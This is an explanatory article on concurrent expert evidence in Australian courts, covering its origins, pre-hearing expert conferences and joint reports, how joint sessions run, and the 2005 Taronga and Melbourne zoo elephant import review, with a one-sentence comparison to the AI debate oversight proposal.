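# Concurrent expert evidence: questioning opposing experts together to expose flaws in complex testimony

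## Expert witnesses and the origin of concurrent evidence

Concurrent expert evidence is a court procedure in which the experts for opposing parties take the oath together, answer the same questions in turn, and comment on and question each other's reasoning in front of the judge. It is nicknamed "hot-tubbing" because several experts share one witness box. Australian courts and tribunals developed the procedure from the 1980s, mainly for civil cases, and courts elsewhere have since adapted it. It should help a judge who lacks the experts' training see where they disagree and whose analysis is weaker. Researchers who study how people could supervise more knowledgeable AI systems have proposed a method with some of the same features, called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner.

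### What an expert witness does

Most witnesses may tell a court only about facts they know directly, but an expert witness may also give opinions. The Evidence Act 1995 of New South Wales (NSW) allows this for a person with "specialised knowledge based on training, study or experience". Justice Pepper of the Land and Environment Court of NSW explains in *'Hot-Tubbing'* (2015) that the law also requires the expert to state the assumptions behind the opinion and the reasoning that leads to the conclusion. In *Dasreef v Hawchar* (2011), a case about a worker's exposure to silica dust, an expert gave a number for the exposure without measuring the dust or calculating its likely level. Nothing in his evidence showed that his experience equipped him to give more than a "ballpark figure". The High Court of Australia held that the trial judge should have ruled on whether the number was admissible.

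English courts once found their own experts. In the early and mid 18th century judges sought out merchants to explain commercial documents, but by the end of the century the parties were calling the experts, according to the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Report 109* (2005). Complaints about this were common by the middle of the 19th century. In *Using the "Hot Tub"* (2017), Justice Steven Rares of the Federal Court of Australia retells a story that Sir George Jessel, a senior English judge, told in 1876. Jessel said that when he was counsel in an earlier case, his solicitor consulted 68 experts before finding one who supported their client. In such a case, the court does not hear the opinions of the experts who were passed over.

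### Sequential evidence

In the traditional method, called sequential evidence, each party calls its own expert during its own part of the case, starting with the plaintiff. The plaintiff's expert gives evidence in chief, either by answering questions from the plaintiff's lawyer or by adopting a written report. The defendant's lawyer then cross-examines the expert, testing their qualifications, assumptions and reasoning. The plaintiff's lawyer may then re-examine the expert to clear up points raised in cross-examination. The plaintiff's other witnesses testify next. Once the defendant's case begins, the defendant's expert goes through the same stages.

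Days or weeks of unrelated evidence can separate the two experts' testimony. Rares describes a cross-examiner taking each expert through every contested assumption, then asking the expert to adopt the other side's assumptions. By the time the second expert gives evidence, the context may have changed, and the judge has to work out from notes and transcript whether the two were answering the same question. The second expert's objections also reach the first only through a lawyer, who may not fully understand them.

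Even a short, simple conflict between experts can be impossible for a judge to resolve. Justice Garry Downes gave an example in a 2006 talk to barristers, which he credited to a retired judge, Hal Sperling. Downes was then president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, a federal body that reviews government decisions. In the example, a patient claimed that a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in the patient's lungs. One expert said the substance was obvious on the X-ray, while the other saw only common variations within the normal range. Sperling asked what a judge was supposed to do with such evidence.

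### The complaints that drove reform

The oldest complaint is adversarial bias, the tendency of an expert's evidence to favour the party who chose and pays the expert. It can be subtler than outright lying. Pepper points to the small pool of experts in planning and environmental disputes, who have reason to stay on good terms with the people likely to hire them again. Peter McClellan, then chief judge of the same court, thought few could resist the pressure. In *Expert Witnesses* (2005) he said that only "the most extraordinary person" would readily admit under cross-examination that the client's money was wasted.

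Lord Woolf, an English judge who led a large inquiry into civil justice in the mid-1990s, turned these complaints into a programme of reform. His consultation paper, *Expert Evidence* (1996), listed specific abuses: experts acted as partisan advocates, lawyers pressed them to "improve" their reports, and solicitors sometimes told them not to agree when a court ordered opposing experts to meet. Downes quotes a well-known line from Woolf's *Access to Justice* report, that experts had once been genuinely independent but were now "in practice hired guns".

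In 1997, the barrister Ian Freckelton, the psychologist Prasuna Reddy and the legal academic Hugh Selby sent a questionnaire on expert evidence to all 478 Australian judges, and 244 replied. The Australian Institute of Judicial Administration published the results in 1999 as *Australian Judicial Perspectives on Expert Evidence*. Of the judges who answered the question on bias, 28% had encountered it often and 68% occasionally. Several distinguished bias from dishonesty, and one wrote that experts were "honest, but not necessarily objective". About 70% of judges admitted that they had at times failed to understand expert evidence, and about 20% often had difficulty weighing one expert's opinion against another's. Half thought that a courtroom was an adequate place to test expert theories, and a third disagreed.

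The survey is weaker evidence than reformers supposed when they cited it as proof that bias was the main problem. In *Judging Surveys* (2005), the legal scholar Gary Edmond re-examined its figures. About 35% of judges had picked bias as the most serious problem, more than picked any other answer. But the questionnaire offered bias as one option and split bad lawyering into several. When Edmond added together the failures to prove the basis of an opinion, to examine in chief properly and to cross-examine effectively, they came to 39%. He also noted that 85% of judges had encountered partisan experts, while only 40% called this a significant problem for fact-finding. The survey is also old, and the psychologist Kristy Martire (2016) writes that its findings "can no longer be considered current". Edmond's criticism does not undermine the broader finding that many judges were unhappy with both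 the experts and the way lawyers questioned them.

Rares reports that experts also feared, with justification, that lawyers were using cross-examination to twist their views. A witness under cross-examination may answer only what the lawyer asks, even when the question rests on a misunderstanding. His example is the English barrister Norman Birkett's cross-examination of an engineer in a 1931 case about a car fire. Birkett opened by asking for the coefficient of expansion of brass. The engineer could not make sense of the question, and his credibility collapsed. Later critics pointed out that the answer depends on the proportions of copper and zinc in the brass, which Birkett had not given. A better expert might have said so at once. No second engineer was there to comment, so the court could not quickly tell whether the witness was ignorant or the question was defective.

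Some experts who appear to contradict each other have no technical disagreement. Each party gives its expert a set of facts to assume, and nobody asks whether the expert would reach the other side's conclusion on the other side's facts. Rares thought from his years as a barrister that this was often the real source of conflict. The experts then argue about the assumptions, which is largely pointless because neither has first-hand knowledge of what happened. He gives the example of a 2016 case about a financial adviser whose clients risked losing their homes. One expert counted the family home as part of the client's investments and the other left it out. When they gave evidence together, they explained that the first was measuring the risk to all the client's assets, while the second was measuring the risk that bad investments would force the client to sell the home. Each accepted that the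 other's method suited the other's question, and the judge found that they generally agreed on the analysis.

### The case for keeping two experts

Downes rejected much of this diagnosis. After 32 years of examining expert witnesses as a barrister and four of hearing them as a judge, he believed that very few deliberately shaped their evidence to suit the party who hired them. He argued that parties tend to settle hopeless cases, so most disputes that reach a hearing involve real doubt. Honest experts may differ because their discipline is unsettled, because they belong to different schools of thought, or because one has worked with zoo animals and the other with wild ones. They may have heard different histories from the same patient, or judge the same X-ray differently. Downes saw value in hearing each view from someone who believes it, and did not mind even "hired guns" so long as their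 opinions were sustainable and open to evaluation.

Downes's confidence that deliberate distortion "emerges" is hard to check, because judges never learn of the distortions they miss. A party can also select an honest expert for a favourable opinion, as Jessel's client could have done after dozens of refusals. Still, if most disagreement between experts is genuine, as Downes argues, a remedy should give the court a better way to compare them, because silencing one of them loses information.

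### Codes of conduct and single experts

Courts first tried to change how experts saw their job. In *The Ikarian Reefer*, a 1993 English shipping case, Justice Cresswell set out the duties of an expert witness: to give independent and unbiased opinions, never to act as an advocate, to disclose facts that count against the conclusion, and to tell the other side about any change of mind. The Federal Court of Australia issued guidelines for expert witnesses in 1998. In 1999 the Supreme Court of New South Wales adopted a rule that an expert's paramount duty in professional negligence cases is to the court, and in 2000 it extended its new rules to civil cases generally.

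Since 2016 Australia's superior courts have used a common code of conduct, which places an expert's duty to assist the court impartially above any duty to the party who pays. The expert must list the assumptions, reasons and literature behind each opinion, name anyone else whose tests the opinion relies on, say which questions fall outside the expert's field, and admit when an opinion is provisional. These requirements make a report easier to check and may discourage an expert from shading an opinion. They do not stop a party from choosing the one expert in a dozen who agrees with it, and that expert can sign the declaration in good faith. *Behavioural ethics to uphold expert bias in courts* (Neilson, 2020) describes the work of three researchers who argued that expert bias in Australian courts was going largely unchecked despite the codes.

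The more drastic remedy was to have only one expert on each subject, chosen jointly by the parties or appointed by the court. Queensland's rules presume a single expert, as the legal journal Hearsay notes in *The Duties and Responsibilities of an Expert Witness*, and the NSW Law Reform Commission made single experts central to its proposals in 2005. McClellan encouraged them in the Land and Environment Court, which had 171 court-appointed experts between March 2004 and April 2005. In 2010 it had none, and only five experts chosen jointly by the parties. Pepper attributes the fall partly to doubts about the fairness of court-appointed experts and partly to the court's use of commissioners, who are members of the court with technical training. Rares also connects it with the spread of concurrent evidence. Downes made the basic objection to single experts in response to Sperling's X-ray example.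 A single expert would have been one of the two who gave evidence, so the choice of expert would have decided the case, with no second opinion to test the first. Single experts remain useful for matters closer to measurement, such as noise or traffic.

### How experts came to give evidence together

Nobody has settled who first put opposing experts in the witness box together. Downes mentions Justice Lockhart, Justice Gzell (then still a barrister) and "others who claim to have been involved", but declines to enter what he calls an unseemly debate. Rares says Lockhart, as president of the Trade Practices Tribunal, which heard competition cases, played a leading part in bringing the technique into Australian law.

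In *Concurrent Evidence in Perspective*, Freckelton tentatively traces the procedure's origin in the courts to *Spika Trading v Royal Insurance*, a 1985 case about flood damage in the Supreme Court of New South Wales. The two parties called five hydrologists between them. Justice Rogers had all five sit in the body of the courtroom and let them comment on and disagree with one another's evidence. He said afterwards that they had explained the technical problems successfully, and the lawyers agreed that the procedure had shortened the hearing. Rogers and the lawyers were judging their own experiment and had no comparable trial to measure it against, but the case gave other judges a precedent. By 1992 Sir Laurence Street was using the technique in arbitrations and had published standard directions for it.

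Lockhart's tribunal gave one of the earliest written accounts of the procedure in *Re Queensland Independent Wholesalers* (1995), which Edmond reproduces in *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009). After all the other evidence was in, four economists took the oath, one straight after another, and each explained his or her opinion on the issues that the evidence had raised. Each then gave an opinion on the other three opinions. The lawyers cross-examined only after that, and they could either finish with one economist before starting on the next or put a single subject to several of them in turn. Re-examination followed the same pattern. The whole process took three and a half hours. Lockhart said he aimed to remove the experts "from the adversary process as far as possible", but he kept cross-examination and moved it to the end.

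Australian judges could rearrange a trial in this way because most of them decided civil cases alone. By the late 1980s, as Edmond explains, most Australian jurisdictions had followed England and effectively abolished the civil jury. A judge who will decide the facts can interrupt an expert to clear up a point, and can discount a doubtful opinion in the written judgment instead of excluding it beforehand. Jurors must normally pass their questions to the judge, who hears from the lawyers before asking them, and this would repeatedly interrupt a free discussion among experts. Some civil cases still had juries, including a 2001 trial before McClellan in which the jury had to choose between opposing experts on whether tobacco smoke at work had caused a woman's cancer of the larynx.

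McClellan did more than anyone to make the procedure routine. He adopted it as chief judge of the Land and Environment Court, where he also used court-appointed experts, and took it with him when he became a senior judge of the Supreme Court of New South Wales. He described it as "essentially a discussion chaired by the judge". Downes's tribunal first made significant use of the procedure in a 2001 dispute over the boundaries of the Coonawarra wine region, and coined the name "concurrent evidence" because it disliked "hot tubs". In 2006 Justice Biscoe's *Expert Witnesses* described a lively debate still under way in New South Wales over the Law Reform Commission's recommendations, which included both single experts and concurrent evidence. By 2015 concurrent evidence was, in Pepper's words, "the norm rather than the exception" in the Land and Environment Court, usually after the experts had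 met and written a joint report. By then, courts in England, Canada and Singapore had begun to adopt it.

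## The experts' meeting and joint report before the hearing

Pepper divides concurrent evidence into seven stages, four of which come before the hearing. The parties or the court identify the issues that need expert evidence, and each expert writes a report. The experts then meet without lawyers in a joint conference, which some courts call a conclave, and write a joint report of what they agree on, what they still dispute and why. The conference and joint report became the default for experts who are to give oral evidence in the District Court of New South Wales in January 2016, as Romaniuk, Smith and Kumar explained in *The new default* (2016).

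### Agreeing on the questions

Mondaq's *Expert conclaves* describes experts who answer different questions as passing each other like "ships in the night". To avoid this, the Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016) encourages the parties to agree on the questions, facts and assumptions before they hire experts. Any list of issues for the conference must be worded neutrally.

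In personal injury cases in the Supreme Court of New South Wales, the parties have 14 days after the last expert report to agree on the issues the experts will discuss. If they fail, they must go back to the judge. In *Concurrent evidence*, a chapter of guidance for the state's judges, McClellan adds that each issue should help resolve a controversy in the case and, if possible, allow a brief answer.

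The parties also choose what the experts will read. The Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Conference of Expert Witnesses Policy* (2015) lists the pleadings, the relevant expert reports and, preferably, a single statement of the facts the experts should assume. Where the parties dispute those facts, the statement gives both versions, and the experts may have to answer the questions for each version. The experts do not decide which version is true or which witness to believe.

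Each expert usually writes an individual report before the conference, although the judge can order only a joint report. In patent cases under the Federal Court of Australia's *Intellectual Property Practice Note* (2025), the patent owner's expert also writes a "primer" of technical background that should be uncontroversial, and the challenger's expert summarises what people in the field commonly knew when the patent application was first filed. Each expert then marks up the other's text to show any disagreement, so they have begun to separate the points they agree on from those they dispute before they meet.

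### The joint conference

In the Land and Environment Court, the experts meet in person if they can. They bring their notes, surveys and photographs, and may visit the site first. They can choose one of the experts as chair and appoint someone to note what they agree on. The Federal Court can appoint a facilitator, such as a registrar (a court official).

The experts then work through the list of issues. The Land and Environment Court expects "genuine dialogue" and does not accept a joint report that only compiles the experts' earlier positions. The experts may not add issues to the list, but they can name others in the report, and the parties can then ask the judge for a further conference. In planning cases, the experts can also look for a way round a disagreement. If they dispute whether a proposed building meets bushfire rules, for example, they may be able to outline a design change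 that satisfies them all.

The general New South Wales rules let a judge order a conference with or without the parties and their lawyers, and the Land and Environment Court keeps lawyers out unless the judge directs otherwise. An expert who needs help may contact the lawyers, but the two sides' lawyers must normally reply jointly. The lawyers may explain the legal process, supply documents and correct factual misunderstandings. The District Court's standard orders instead leave the parties to arrange how their experts confer, and a party that wants a formal conclave must ask for one, according to the Law Society of NSW (2018).

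In the Federal Court, lawyers also stay away from the meeting unless the court orders otherwise, and they must not encourage an expert to withhold agreement. Under the model instructions for patent experts, they may not discuss the case with a party or its lawyers from the start of the meeting until the experts sign the joint report, unless the other side consents. The experts send questions about procedure to the registrar, with a copy to the other experts, and may contact the lawyers only about practical arrangements such as travel.

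### The joint report and how far it binds

The experts sometimes set out their agreements and disagreements in a table. In some Federal Court cases, particularly claims to native title (the traditional land rights of Indigenous Australians), a registrar drafts part or all of the report and asks the experts to confirm that it is accurate.

The parties and the judge can read the signed report, but the discussion behind it is mostly confidential. In New South Wales, nobody may refer at a hearing to what the experts said in the conference unless the parties agree. Pepper mentions an exception for allegations of bad faith. The Federal Court can order that the outcome of a conference held during mediation stay confidential until the mediation ends. Its instructions for patent cases forbid the experts from ever showing their drafts to the lawyers.

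The experts' agreement binds them more tightly than it binds the parties. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Joint Conferences of Expert Witnesses* (2005) lists "binding experts to their position" among the aims of a conference. A lawyer can use the joint report to cross-examine an expert who departs from it. Under the Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Court direction regarding expert witnesses*, either side may put the report before the judge as evidence of the matters agreed, and neither may call a different expert on the same issues without the judge's permission. A party that dislikes its own expert's concession can still argue against it, but may have no expert evidence to support its argument. Edmond therefore calls the joint report binding "practically if not always technically".

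Under the English rule, *Discussions between experts* (1999), the experts' agreement does not bind the parties unless they expressly accept it. The Federal Court's 2016 provisions on conferences and joint reports contain no clause that binds the parties. They are still current, since the court's *Practice Notes* page lists them beside notes issued as late as September 2026.

### Why a private meeting can narrow a dispute

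Pepper gives several reasons, taken from a 2003 article by Justice James Wood of the Supreme Court of New South Wales. An expert with an extreme view has to justify it to someone who knows the field and can ask why the expert chose a particular method or left out a measurement. Conceding a point is also easier away from the client. One expert told Edmond that with the client in the room "you feel a little bit more heat" to give the evidence you prepared. The experts may also disagree only because one has facts that the other has never seen.

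A conference can also clear up disagreements that are only apparent, like the one in the financial adviser's case. The Federal Court tells patent experts that an apparent difference is sometimes an "artefact" of how the lawyers and experts put the written evidence together. Rares found that even when two reports looked vastly different, the dispute usually came down to one or two points of principle after a conference. In *Australasian Performing Right Association v Monster Communications*, which he heard, each expert accepted the other's conclusions once they adopted the other's assumptions. That left the experts nothing to dispute, and the case depended on ordinary facts. A joint report can also show the lawyers that some of those facts do not matter, so they need not cross-examine other witnesses about them. Rares supports the procedure and was describing his own cases, so his account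 shows that a conference can have this effect but is not a reliable guide to how often it does.

The experts' conference worked very well in *Gangemi*, a 2005 planning case in Western Australia. Two experts disagreed about land capability, meaning the uses a piece of land could support. The State Administrative Tribunal asked them to confer during the hearing, which is later than usual, and then to give evidence together. They agreed on every issue of land capability and drew a joint plan of the productive farmland on the site. The tribunal thought this was far more effective than cross-examining each of them at length, and gave much of the credit to the lawyers, who had been "extremely co-operative". Edmond, who quotes the decision, suspects that such co-operation is necessary for success.

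It was missing among the experts in *Synergy Environmental Planning v Cessnock City Council (No 2)*, decided the same year in the Land and Environment Court. They had held joint conferences but could not agree on a record of what had happened in them. They also remained far apart on the technical questions, so the court had to decide those itself. Without a neutral note-taker, the only accounts of a private meeting are the participants' own. The court's 2015 policy allows for a note-taker, but only if the experts agree to have one.

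Other conferences fail because an expert will not take part properly. Practitioners with long experience of meetings between accounting and valuation experts describe one such type in an article published by the Australian Insurance Law Association (AILA, 2019). The "not here, not now" expert attends but will discuss only procedure, which makes the meeting extremely short and may breach the court's order.

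Sharing new facts can also cause trouble. In litigation over a coal deposit at Monto in Queensland, the experts held 17 facilitated conclaves and produced 17 joint reports over the first 48 days of hearing. Wood and Potter, who work in forensic accounting, report that some experts tried to introduce new information and analyses in the conclaves. New material may correct a mistake, but if it first appears in a closed meeting, the other expert has little time to check it and the lawyers have had no chance to object.

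### How lawyers and experts can work around it

Edmond objects that the reform may change which experts get hired. If lawyers cannot attend the conference, they have more reason to choose an expert who, without their help, understands what the client's case requires, makes no damaging concessions and still looks credible to a judge. Lawyers would then rely more on experienced experts who specialize in litigation, whom Woolf's reforms were meant to discourage.

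This is a prediction based on incentives. Edmond conducted more than fifty formal interviews with experts, lawyers, judges and court workers in New South Wales, but did not compare the experts whom lawyers hired before and after the reform. One barrister he interviewed said that judges and commissioners knew who the "hired guns" were and ignored them, so it was pointless to go to court with one. That may deter lawyers from hiring an obvious partisan, but it does little about an experienced expert with a good reputation who is skilled at conceding nothing important. The code of conduct does not help much either, because a judge can rarely tell stubbornness from sincere belief.

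Lawyers can also regain influence after the meeting. Pepper reports cases in which experts agreed at the conference and then withdrew or changed their position after talking to lawyers. The court then receives what McClellan called an opinion "filtered by the lawyers". The Expert Witness Institute's *When lawyers interfere with a joint statement* describes an English case in which an expert suspected that the other side's lawyers had been involved in changes between the statement's third and fourth versions.

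The ban on contact in the Federal Court's patent instructions responds directly to this risk. The Land and Environment Court instead forbids experts to produce draft or interim joint reports and requires them to send the final one to both sides' lawyers at the same time. An expert who backs away from the joint report after signing it will face a hard cross-examination. But none of this stops a lawyer from making the client's needs clear before the conference begins. Edmond expects that lawyers will know in advance what their expert will say and will put considerable pressure on the expert to stick to it.

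Whoever writes the joint report gains some control over it, because the writer chooses the order of the points, the wording of each agreement and how much space an objection gets. One expert told Edmond about always offering to write it, and found it "mind-blowing" that the other expert was always happy to add comments afterwards, because "you take control of the whole process". The other expert can ask for changes, but another interviewee described the resulting exchange of edits as endless. The Federal Court suggests that patent experts each draft an answer before exchanging drafts, or divide the topics between them. Either would help, and so would a draft written by a registrar, although the experts would still have to read that draft carefully.

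The hardest weakness to fix is that a private compromise can hide something the judge ought to hear. Edmond gives the example of three neurosurgeons meeting out of sight of the lawyers and the judge. They share professional interests, and by agreeing they can end a lawsuit, avoid cross-examination and still receive substantial fees. They may even be able to limit their profession's liability for its mistakes. Once they agree, anyone else will find it difficult to learn why they agreed or to reopen the point.

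Courts answer that each expert must use independent judgment, and the Federal Court tells patent experts not to feel pressured into agreement. These instructions depend on the experts' good faith, which Edmond doubts. The rules on the joint report do not help much, because the Federal Court and the New South Wales courts ask for reasons where the experts disagree but do not expressly require them where they agree. A short explanation of each important agreement, including what made an expert change position, would let the judge see whether new evidence had persuaded the expert. It would also make the report longer, and some experts might concede less if they had to explain themselves in public.

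### Agreement and accuracy

Experts can agree and still be wrong. They may share a mistaken belief common in their field, one may give way to a more senior or forceful colleague, or they may split the difference. In a 2015 case about building defects, *Owners – Strata Plan No 72381 v Meriton Apartments*, the two sides' experts started with vastly different estimates of the cost of repairs and then reached agreement in a joint report, according to Kerin Benson Lawyers. One expert might have found an error in the other's figures, or both might have moved towards the middle to finish the job, and the agreed figure alone would not show which had happened.

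How much this matters depends on the question. Edmond points out that town planners can reasonably negotiate over the size of a building. They may be helping to design an acceptable outcome, and a compromise that meets everyone's objections can be a good one. But whether a doctor's failure to perform a test caused an injury is a question of fact, and experts cannot make an answer true by compromising on it.

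In 2001 Wood cautiously proposed extending joint conferences to criminal cases. He imagined a defence expert whose doubts disappear once the prosecution explains its evidence, so that the accused can plead guilty early and receive a lighter sentence. Edmond objected that the state often has more resources and more experienced experts, and that a meeting could warn the prosecution of weaknesses in its case in time to repair them. The defence expert's doubts might also be correct. The Supreme Court's practice note on joint conferences does not apply to criminal proceedings.

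### Meeting before writing: the Queensland model

Experts usually write their reports before they meet to discuss them. By then each has signed an opinion, and the client may have built a case on it. In Queensland's Planning and Environment Court, the experts meet before anyone has written an individual report, and they form their opinions while testing one another's reasoning. They have no contact with the parties or the lawyers during this process.

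Such separation may weaken adversarial bias, which can mislead the judge. In a specialist court, overly adversarial expert evidence can also cause the whole hearing to miscarry, according to *Using ADR Techniques to Enhance the Integrity and Utility of Expert Evidence*, a paper from Queensland's Land Court.

Judge Rackemann of the Planning and Environment Court approves of the thinking behind concurrent evidence, but argues that it is "too limited in its application" and comes too late to replace proper management of experts earlier in the case. He thinks its promoters have given the impression that it is *the* way to take expert evidence and is enough on its own, when it is one tool among several. If two experts discover in the witness box that they agree, the parties have already paid for the reports and trial preparation. An expert who has defended a position in writing for months may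 also be less willing to drop it.

This argument is strongest against a court that uses the joint session without a proper conference beforehand. It is weaker against the full New South Wales procedure, where the experts should already have met and the difference is mainly whether they write down their opinions before or after they talk. Rix (2024), in *Preliminary (pre-report) experts' meetings*, describes a similar practice in England's Technology and Construction Court, where experts usually meet before exchanging reports. The aim is to let them speak independently without worrying about departing from what they have already written.

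The Queensland order has its own drawback. Without individual reports, nobody outside the meeting knows what each expert thought beforehand. If a confident expert talks a colleague out of a sound opinion, that opinion may never reach the judge, so Edmond's worry about hidden negotiation is stronger here. The parties also still choose the experts. The Federal Court allows a compromise, in which the experts exchange draft reports, meet, and then finalise the reports. The drafts record each expert's starting position, although an expert may already feel some commitment to a draft once the other side has it.

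## What happens when the experts give evidence together

After their joint report, the experts give evidence side by side in a joint session on the issues they still dispute. The Federal Court of Australia's Concurrent Expert Evidence Guidelines, part of its current practice note of 2016, describe how to run the session and leave the judge free to adapt the procedure. In a 2010 paper on his own practice, Rares observed that the procedure can change even from one topic to the next within a session.

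### Arranging the session

The judge decides whether to hold a joint session after considering the parties' views. The Federal Court considers one whenever two or more experts in the same field will give evidence on the same or related topics. According to its guidelines, a joint session may not help in some patent cases, where the whole case consists of conflicts within a field, but the guidelines do not rule one out.

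The lawyers should discuss the agenda beforehand, including the order of questions and whether cross-examination will happen during the joint session or after it. The Federal Court can use concurrent evidence without prior notice. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2024, generally decides whether to use it at least a week before the hearing. Notice matters because a lawyer who has prepared to question one witness at a time must rearrange the questions by topic.

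A joint session often takes place after both parties' ordinary witnesses have testified, so the experts can take account of what those witnesses said. But each expert then no longer testifies as part of the client's own case, which interrupts the account each side is building. Edmond therefore expects lawyers to argue about when the session should take place.

The experts in one field come forward together and take the oath or affirmation. They need to sit where they can all reach their documents, but most Australian courtrooms have a witness box built for one person. Some judges use the jury box or bring in extra tables, and in the smallest courtrooms the experts sit at the lawyers' table. In *Strong Wise v Esso*, a 2010 case with eight expert witnesses in five fields, Rares held a separate session for each field, so the three master mariners gave evidence together, as did the two metallurgical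 engineers. Each group had a large table and a single microphone.

### The open discussion

The judge begins by explaining the procedure, which may be unlike anything the experts have experienced in court. Each expert can then summarise their current opinion and the main disagreements. In *Strong Wise*, one expert usually gave this summary and the other accepted it or added a few remarks.

The judge then takes the experts through the joint report or list of issues, one issue at a time. Each expert answers and comments on the other's answer. They may also question each other directly if the judge thinks it appropriate. The judge can ask questions throughout. Edmond, who spent months observing hearings in 2007 and 2008, found that the judge often presided over this part and that most early questions were requests for explanation. The Administrative Review Tribunal generally keeps the parties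 and their lawyers out of the discussion until the experts have finished.

Accounts differ on how much the experts question each other. According to Rares, they generally exchange views freely and with respect. A barrister told Edmond that this "never happens". One expert reported very rarely volunteering information, and another thought it inappropriate to challenge a colleague's beliefs. A third welcomed the chance to ask questions, because an expert may bring out something that the judge and lawyers would have missed. These are individual impressions, but they suggest that allowing experts to question each other does not ensure that they will. A judge who wants them to test each other's evidence may have to ask each of them directly whether the last answer was right.

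### The lawyers' questions and the closing statements

Most of the sessions Edmond watched began with an open discussion, after which the lawyers took control and the hearing became more like a conventional trial. The lawyers rarely needed to take their own experts through their evidence, so they usually went straight to cross-examining the opposing experts.

Rares asks the lawyers to name their topics first and then deals with each topic in turn. Under the Federal Court's guidelines, the experts' list of issues does not limit what a lawyer may ask, although the judge controls the cross-examination as a whole. The judge can let a lawyer question one expert alone on an issue and then invite the others to comment. If an issue concerns only one expert, the lawyer should tell the judge in advance, who can then consider leaving it until after the joint session.

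When experts give evidence together, a lawyer who receives an unfavourable answer, or does not understand it, can ask the client's own expert to comment. In Rares's experience this makes it harder for the first expert to be evasive. It also stops lawyers from pursuing a point only because they mistook their own confusion for evasion by the witness.

Some lawyers are unsure how vigorously they may cross-examine after a friendly discussion, and Edmond found that experts were sometimes unsure how freely they could speak. For example, an expert might refuse to keep to the question, citing the overriding duty to help the court. One barrister told Edmond that they would cross-examine even if the judge thought it undesirable, because a party is still entitled to test the evidence. The Federal Court's guidelines support this view by requiring the judge to give the lawyers an adequate opportunity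 to question every expert about each issue.

At the end, the judge can invite the experts to summarise their views, especially if they have changed their minds or need to clarify something. An expert who felt unfairly treated in cross-examination can then explain what they meant. Rares warns that this explanation may be self-serving. If it raises anything new, he lets the lawyers cross-examine again so that the expert's evidence doesn't end with an untested claim.

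### Sixteen experts on eight elephants

In July 2005 the Australian environment minister allowed Taronga Zoo in Sydney to import five Asian elephants from Thailand and Melbourne Zoo to import three. Three animal welfare groups asked the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review the decision. Downes presided with two other members, and Rares, then a barrister, led the case for the welfare groups. The hardest question was whether the zoos were "suitably equipped" to care for the elephants in confinement and meet their "behavioural and biological needs".

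The Administrative Appeals Tribunal's *The International Fund for Animal Welfare (Australia) Pty Ltd* (2005), the first of two decisions in the case, lists seventeen expert witnesses. One sent only a report. The other sixteen completed their oral evidence within four hearing days, as Downes told barristers in his 2006 talk for the Tribunal. Some had made their careers in zoos and others had worked with elephants in the wild. Downes said they all had doctorates, but the decision lists several who did not, including Alan Roocroft, a consultant with no academic qualifications who had worked with elephants for more than 40 years.

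Experts on similar subjects first held joint conferences in groups of up to four. At the hearing each group took the oath and sat together, although one expert joined by telephone from New Delhi and two by video link from different parts of the United Kingdom. The members received the group's joint report and invited each expert in turn to give the essential points of his or her evidence, which some declined to do. Each expert could then question the others or comment on what they had said. The members asked questions throughout, and the lawyers asked theirs last.

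The zoos' chief executives gave expert evidence in these groups, but the lawyers cross-examined them separately, in the usual way, on other matters. This kept disputes about ordinary facts out of the experts' discussion.

### What the elephant experts settled

The members found little conflict in the evidence until the experts reached their conclusions. The experts agreed that elephants walk long distances in the wild, with estimates of between 8 and 22 kilometres a day. Hard floors and excess weight can damage their feet. In small enclosures, without training or other activities, elephants start to sway and nod their heads repeatedly.

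Several witnesses for the welfare groups also accepted points that helped the zoos. The groups had objected that the elephants were unrelated, whereas wild elephants live in families. Joyce Poole, who had researched elephants for 30 years, conceded that the zoos' plans were good for unrelated animals that had to form a new group. Jacob Cheeran, a veterinary surgeon from India, said that elephants were endangered because they were losing their habitat. His evidence helped persuade the members that importing eight would not harm the species' chances of survival.

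The joint sessions may not have caused these concessions. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal's decision does not show whether another expert, a lawyer or a tribunal member prompted Poole's answer, and ordinary cross-examination might have produced the same one. The experts may also have held many of their shared views before they met.

The clearest agreement came from the two experts in the United Kingdom. Robert Atkinson was head of wildlife at the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, and Miranda Stevenson directed the British and Irish zoo association. They could confer only by telephone, but they produced several pages setting out where they agreed and disagreed. At the hearing Atkinson summarised their differences, which included whether to import elephants and how early to breed them, and Stevenson accepted his summary. Atkinson also accepted some of her criticisms of a report on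 zoo elephants that two Oxford zoologists had prepared for the RSPCA.

Downes later used the pair to show how well the procedure worked. But he and his colleagues had written in their decision that the pair's evidence was of limited help because it did not address the precise legal tests. Roocroft and Mike Keele, the deputy director of Oregon Zoo, gave more useful evidence on those tests. Two experts can describe their disagreement clearly and fairly and still leave the judge without an answer to the legal question.

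### What the experts left in dispute

The experts never agreed whether the zoos would meet the elephants' needs. Taronga's main outdoor area covered about 2,000 square metres, and the members estimated that an elephant could walk at most 55 metres there without turning. The main witnesses for the welfare groups, including Roocroft and Poole, concluded that the facilities were inadequate. The zoos relied on Keele, Stevenson and two of their own employees. The employees knew the elephants best because they had lived with them in Thailand for many months, but they also had an interest in the project.

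The members asked how anyone could measure an elephant's distress, but the experts had no test that helped, which left the members with what they called in their decision "the conflicting impressions of the experts". They resolved the question partly by interpreting the law, reasoning that rules that referred to confining the animals could not require a zoo to reproduce life in the wild. They also noted Keele's evidence that some elephants in enclosures of up to 75 acres used only as much space as they needed for food, water and shade. They found the zoos' enclosures large enough, given the plans for training and other activities.

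They were not satisfied about the barn floors, which were concrete under thin rubber. They relied partly on a visit to both zoos. In Melbourne they had seen the resident bull lying on a pile of sandy soil that had moulded to his body. They asked the zoos for more evidence about the floors, the outdoor mounds and mud wallows, and Taronga's plan to walk the female elephants to the male's separate enclosure.

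At a second hearing in January 2006, Atkinson gave evidence by speakerphone together with the heads of the two zoos. *Re The International Fund for Animal Welfare (Australia) Pty Ltd and Ors* (2006), the Administrative Appeals Tribunal's final decision, recounts their disagreement over mud wallows. Guy Cooper, who ran Taronga, thought two were enough for five elephants, because the animals would reshape them and would benefit from some competition for space. Atkinson wanted five, so that each elephant could be alone if it wished, but said he knew of no scientific study of how many wallows elephants need. The members accepted two, provided there was room to expand them.

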